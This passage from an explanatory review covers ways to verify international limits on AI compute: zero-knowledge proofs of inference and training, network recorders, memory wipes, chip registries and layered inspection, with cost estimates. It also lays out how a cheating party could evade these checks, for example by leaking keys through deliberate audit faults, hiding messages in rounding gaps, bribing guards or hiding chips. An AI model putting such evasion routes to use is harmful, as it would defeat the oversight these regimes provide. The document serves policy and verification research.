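Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, could supply the roughly 11,000 proofs in the example above. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times as large would need only ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, because proving time grew more slowly than model size in tests by zkLLM's developers. However, those tests stopped at 13 billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to size, auditing the larger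 model would take about 10,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of the fleet.

Testing only parts of the computation takes less work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the Prover commits to the weights and to a trace of the model's intermediate values. The Verifier then queries parts of the trace and checks that they are consistent with each other. The method assumes that the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect) is public.

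Most existing proofs of large models have this drawback too. They hide the weights but reveal the architecture, which a frontier developer may also want to protect. Cankaya knows of a proof that hides the architecture and leaks only the model's approximate size, but it works for an older type of image model.

A proof also doesn't usually cover exactly what the GPU computed. Most systems first convert the model to whole numbers, and the tiny differences this causes leave some room for hidden messages. Proving the GPU's exact rounding would close this gap, but Cankaya considers this an open and intricate problem. A programming mistake could also leave out one of the equations, which might let the Prover prove something false.

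### Proving a frontier training run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), argue that zero-knowledge proofs could cover the largest training runs. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months and would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. Their proposal works roughly like this:

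1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it on ordinary GPUs and passes the results to a proving program.
4. The program proves that these results match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

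Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the room where auditors handle secrets, but the links still need taps. Without taps, the developer could invent a training run, commit to the invented results and produce valid proofs about them.

The low overhead is plausible because the program never proves the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, making the results exactly repeatable would add 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the cost, and hashing another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Together they would add roughly $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million training budget.

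This estimate covers the burden on training but not the resources needed to produce the proofs. The range for repeatability comes from tests of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Frontier developers also often split each layer across several GPUs, and existing methods for making that repeatable reduce the speed of the links between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

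The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use widely. It also doesn't yet cover training across several sites or traffic inside a server. The project lists 13 open problems, so 36 months looks like a target for a well-funded programme that meets few setbacks.

### Ruling out training without reading the jobs

If a treaty forbids only large training runs, the Verifier may not need to know what each job did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre's work divides into separate small jobs, as inference naturally does.

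A limit on how much new information each job may use could permit long prompts and still rule out large training runs. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes. To continue training a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the data centre needs the latest version of all the weights, which is about 250,000 times as much data.

The paper argues that no data centre could pass its checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even if the owner designed the training method to evade them. If this is right, the Verifier would no longer have to recognise every new training method. But the checks don't detect what the inference is used for, so a data centre that used an approved model for a hacking campaign would pass.

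### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- If the Prover can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, it has failed the audit.
- If the replay gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the job or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault.
- If the audit machines disagree with one another, no result leaves, and an investigation begins.

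A replay that gives a different answer is the hardest result to judge because, as Baker and colleagues warn, replays can fail even when the Prover is honest. If a stray particle changed the original answer, no correct replay will reproduce it, so an honest Prover could not show that it had not cheated in that case.

The rate of failures is more informative. Before the treaty starts, the two sides can measure how often honest jobs fail. If the rate were one in ten million, a fleet handling 17 billion requests a day would produce about 1,700 answers a day that nobody could reproduce. A much higher rate would suggest cheating, but a Prover that kept its false answers well below 1,700 a day could hide them among the honest failures.

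The Verifier's audit machine could also leak data through deliberate faults, even if the parties limit how many faults they allow. If they carry out 1,000 audits a day and tolerate up to two faults, there are 500,501 possible patterns of failed audits, enough to convey almost 19 bits a day. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take two weeks to leak. The Prover should therefore use a separate key for each record, so that a stolen key is of little use.

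If the states don't trust the same machine, they can't use one to settle what a failure means. Harack and colleagues ask whether people should take part in every check or step in only when the automatic system gives an unclear result. The second option would expose fewer secrets, but the treaty would have to say who these people are and what they may see. Cankaya considers this partly a political question and leaves it out of his design. He proposes a step-by-step investigation in which the investigators would see more of the Prover's data at each step than in a normal audit, so a Verifier could gain from provoking disputes.

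## What each approach costs, how soon it could be ready and which chips it covers

States could sign an agreement much faster than anyone could develop new hardware to verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimates the lead times, assuming that the world's most capable states would try to defeat the equipment. By its estimates, a secure processor and enclosure for existing chips would take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to mass-produce and install. Secure accelerators would take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to make up most of the stock. If work started in January 2027, the add-on devices would be in place between early 2029 and early 2030, and secure accelerators would make up most of the stock some time after that.

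Cankaya sets deployment within weeks or months as a requirement for designers, not as a forecast. Comparing it with these lead times also makes his approach look slightly faster than it is, because Scher and Thiergart include development time, whereas his weeks or months can start only after engineers have built a gateway and skilled attackers have failed to break it.

How soon a check can be ready depends as much on the expected opponent as on the technology. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years for location checks based on signal delay, while Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act allows one year. A check that only has to make smuggling unprofitable can be put into use sooner than one that has to withstand attacks by a state's laboratories.

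| Approach | How soon | Cost | Chips it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks against smugglers | About a year (hoped for) | Under $1 million for firmware and up to $12.5 million a year for landmarks (estimated) | Recent chips that are switched on and connected |
| Secure features in new accelerators | More than three years to reach most of the stock (estimated) | No reliable figure | New chips only |
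| FlexHEG added to existing hardware | Two to three years (estimated) | Under $5,000 per unit for an early, insecure prototype (reported by its builders) | Installed chips that inspectors can find and reach |
| Recorders on the frontend | Weeks or months (hoped for) | About 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, for parts (estimated) | All accelerators in a declared, isolated cluster |
| Recorders on optical backend links | No firm date | About 0.5 to 2 percent (estimated) | Clusters whose important traffic leaves the rack |

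### The bill for a monitored data centre

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These limits are his own judgement. In April 2026 he had set the upper limit at 5 percent.

His estimate for the frontend is far below either limit. Cankaya calculates that chatbot traffic from 200,000 GPUs would come to about 600 gigabits per second, and multiplies this by 100 to allow for everything else that crosses the frontend. About 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers could handle that much:

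150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01 percent to that. This excludes installation, guards, radio shielding, storage for the traffic and the computers for audits. Even if the full cost were 100 times as high as that of the parts, it would add only about 1 percent.

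Gateway breakdowns could cost more than the gateway's parts. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day, and it earns nothing while the gateway, its only link to the outside, is down. The gateway therefore has to be at least as reliable as the network around it, which probably means installing spares.

For the backend, he estimates costs of 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data centre's total for the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the optical links between accelerators. At a data centre as expensive as Colossus 1, the two together would cost between $47 million and $186 million, which may exceed his ideal cost but not his maximum.

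The backend figures are less certain because they depend on how well splitters work on very fast links. Splitters weaken the signal, and no suitable amplifier exists for links that use multimode fibre, a cheap type for short distances. The owner would probably have to replace the transceivers on those links. Amodo's comparison of network taps concentrates on loss of light, reliability and delay, but has not yet settled how well splitters work on very fast links. Copper links would need at least a year of preparation before production could start. The optical switches that choose which link to record may also be in short supply.

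There is no comparable estimate for fitting FlexHEG to a whole data centre. If each of 200,000 GPUs needed a unit at the prototype's top price of $5,000, the total would be $1 billion, or about 11 percent of the cost of Colossus 1. Mass production should lower the price, and one device might serve a whole server, but a strong enclosure would cost extra.

### What Amodo measured

The most useful measurements so far are of memory wipes, without which link monitoring can't rule out secret models left inside a cluster. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that Amodo tested a version on H200 hardware. In this version, the Verifier sends only a seed, from which the machine calculates the numbers that fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The machine then has about a millisecond to return any number the Verifier asks for, which is long enough to look it up but too short to recalculate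 it.

This works only if the numbers are slow to calculate, so the machine has to calculate many more than it stores. In one example, filling 130 gigabytes required calculating over 2,000 times as many numbers as would fit, which would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small parts and filling them in parallel greatly reduces the work. From the speeds they measured, Amodo's engineers estimate that filling a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. They corrected their first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

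Disks are much slower to fill. A 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes because its write speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. All connected machines also have to be wiped together, or the owner could move a hidden file from one to another.

A weekly 43-minute wipe would use 0.4 percent of a cluster's time. A weekly 24-hour wipe would use 14 percent, and the lost computing alone would exceed Cankaya's ceiling. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of the system each time. Another option is to keep the storage away from the accelerators so that the Verifier can handle it separately.

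### Retrofitting chips already in use

Link monitoring is much more practical than flexHEG for chips that are already installed, because one gateway serves many accelerators. Cankaya estimates that monitoring the frontend would take 150 FPGAs for 200,000 GPUs. With flexHEG, technicians would have to reach and enclose every server.

New chips are easier to equip with a mechanism because the factory can add it before any owner takes delivery. For chips already sold, someone has to find the owners first. Scher and Thiergart would use declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers to find them, and expect this to be less reliable than control at the factory.

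### Chips that nobody declared

Finding hidden clusters (subgoal 2B) remains a problem for all three approaches. However well the devices work, a meter covers only the chips it is installed on, and a recorder can't monitor a building the owner has hidden. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses only subgoal 2A, undeclared work in known data centres.

Scher and Thiergart advise states to follow the chips instead of relying on a search for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and satellite images are unlikely to show the difference. A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. A tracking system would work roughly like this:

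1. Inspectors at the factories count what they produce.
2. Every company that handles the chips records when it receives them and passes them on.
3. The final owner enters each chip and its location in a registry, and updates the entry after a sale.
4. Inspectors visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips.
5. Guards and cameras at the exits make sure that chips don't leave unnoticed between visits.

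Scher and Thiergart think states could set up a registry and begin inspections within a year, and jointly monitor the exits within two years. The START nuclear treaty is a precedent for such monitoring. Given the Super Micro case, inspectors should also make the chips sign a random challenge. This extra check is useful even to states that distrust the vendor.

The system works best for future chips. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips already exist, with no central record of where they are. Manufacturers' sales records could help find many of them, but chips change hands, and some buyers used false names or intermediaries to evade export rules.

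Suppose the world has five million advanced chips and the registry lists 99 percent of them. If one owner had the other 50,000 and could make them work together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at the speed used in earlier examples. A nearly complete registry could therefore miss enough chips for a forbidden run. Checking a random sample of its entries wouldn't reveal the missing chips, because they have no entries.

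Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might find data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips. Smaller sites would be much harder to detect without a whistleblower or a spy. They also suggest moving chips into fewer, well-guarded data centres, where companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. This would make inspection easier but also give host governments more control over other people's computing.

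Tracking the machines that make chips could prevent secret factories for some years, because the most advanced factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. If a state developed another way to make good chips, perhaps with help from highly capable AI, counting chips at known factories would no longer be enough.

### Which approach suits which rule

| Rule | Most suitable approach | Main gap |
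|---|---|---|
| Exported chips stay in permitted countries | Built-in location checks, with physical inspections | Stolen keys, and chips that are switched off |
| Chips need a licence to operate | Built-in licences for an exporter, flexHEG if both states must approve | A licence is also a kill switch, and recorders can't stop a chip |
| No training run exceeds a computing cap | FlexHEG, or link monitoring with replay of parts of each run | Hidden chips, and no proven interlock |
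| A cluster does inference only | Slow links between small groups of chips, with recorders on those links | Reinforcement learning and training methods that need little communication |
| Only approved models run | Link monitoring with exact replay | Replay of frontier models at scale, and work that never leaves the cluster |
| Approved models have no banned uses | Link monitoring with automatic screening of readable records | Rare cases, and disputes about what a conversation was for |

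For the inference rule, Scher and Thiergart favour a version of RAND's fixed set that works with existing chips. Ordinary network equipment could limit each pod of, say, 128 accelerators to only enough external bandwidth for text, while inspectors and cameras checked the cables. Nobody would need to see the owner's code. They consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon, though a limit strict enough to hinder training could also rule out permitted services that handle images or video.

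The last two rules depend on records of a model's inputs and outputs. Cankaya's version of the approved-models rule also covers models that a company uses only internally. These are harder to check because they may send almost nothing across the frontend.

### Six layers and what they share

Since every approach has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. They call the layers "largely independent" and say that each could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. FlexHEG and separate network taps belong to the same layer in their scheme.

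| Layer | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's activity | The vendor, the chip's keys and its physical protection |
| Network taps | Traffic that should match the declared work | Guarded cables and a trusted place for analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other readings that should match the declared work | Guarded sensors and a trusted place for analysis |
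| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Staff who are willing and able to report |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Accomplices who lie badly |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Sources that the other state has not found |

The first three layers use different evidence, so a Trojan that falsifies a chip's records, for example, doesn't change the reading on a separate power meter. But all three need someone to protect hardware inside the Prover's building. If the Prover bribes the guards, its technicians might be able to extract chip keys, bypass a tap and replace a power meter in one night. The same computers may also analyse the data from both the taps and the sensors.

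A calculation shows how much this matters. If each of the three hardware layers independently missed a violation 30 percent of the time, all three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time. Now add a 10 percent chance that corrupt guards let the Prover defeat all three at once. The chance of missing the violation rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 ≈ 12.4 percent.

Adding a fourth sensor in the same building would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the guards. As Baker and colleagues say, the layers give different kinds of evidence, but their phrase "largely independent" overstates how separate the hardware layers are unless different teams guard them.

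Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation. National intelligence is the most independent layer because it doesn't need the Prover's permission. But its findings are harder to share, and a state may refuse to reveal the source that would convince others.

Baker and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while states will probably be able to get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers can also find a hidden data centre, which no tap can do.

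### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that states could often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. Until secure location checks exist, inspectors can count the chips, and cameras can show that nobody has moved them. Inspectors could also read an inference job's code while measuring the chips' power use, then leave and check only that later readings stay close to the first ones, so the owner would have to show the code only once.

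Letting an inspector look even once could do serious harm. Scher and Thiergart warn that in a world where states need this kind of verification, model weights and code may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. An inspector can take an important training method home just by remembering it. A location check reveals much less, since it may show only the region where a chip is.

Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and because people can't keep up with millions of jobs a day. His recorders would spare inspectors from reading the owner's code, but his design still needs people or cameras on site to monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether the cables are still in place. To limit the risk from a corrupt inspector, he suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

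Scher and Thiergart's optimism also depends on the assumption that major powers want an agreement about as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that urgency, a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres, even though inspections could start sooner than any other method.
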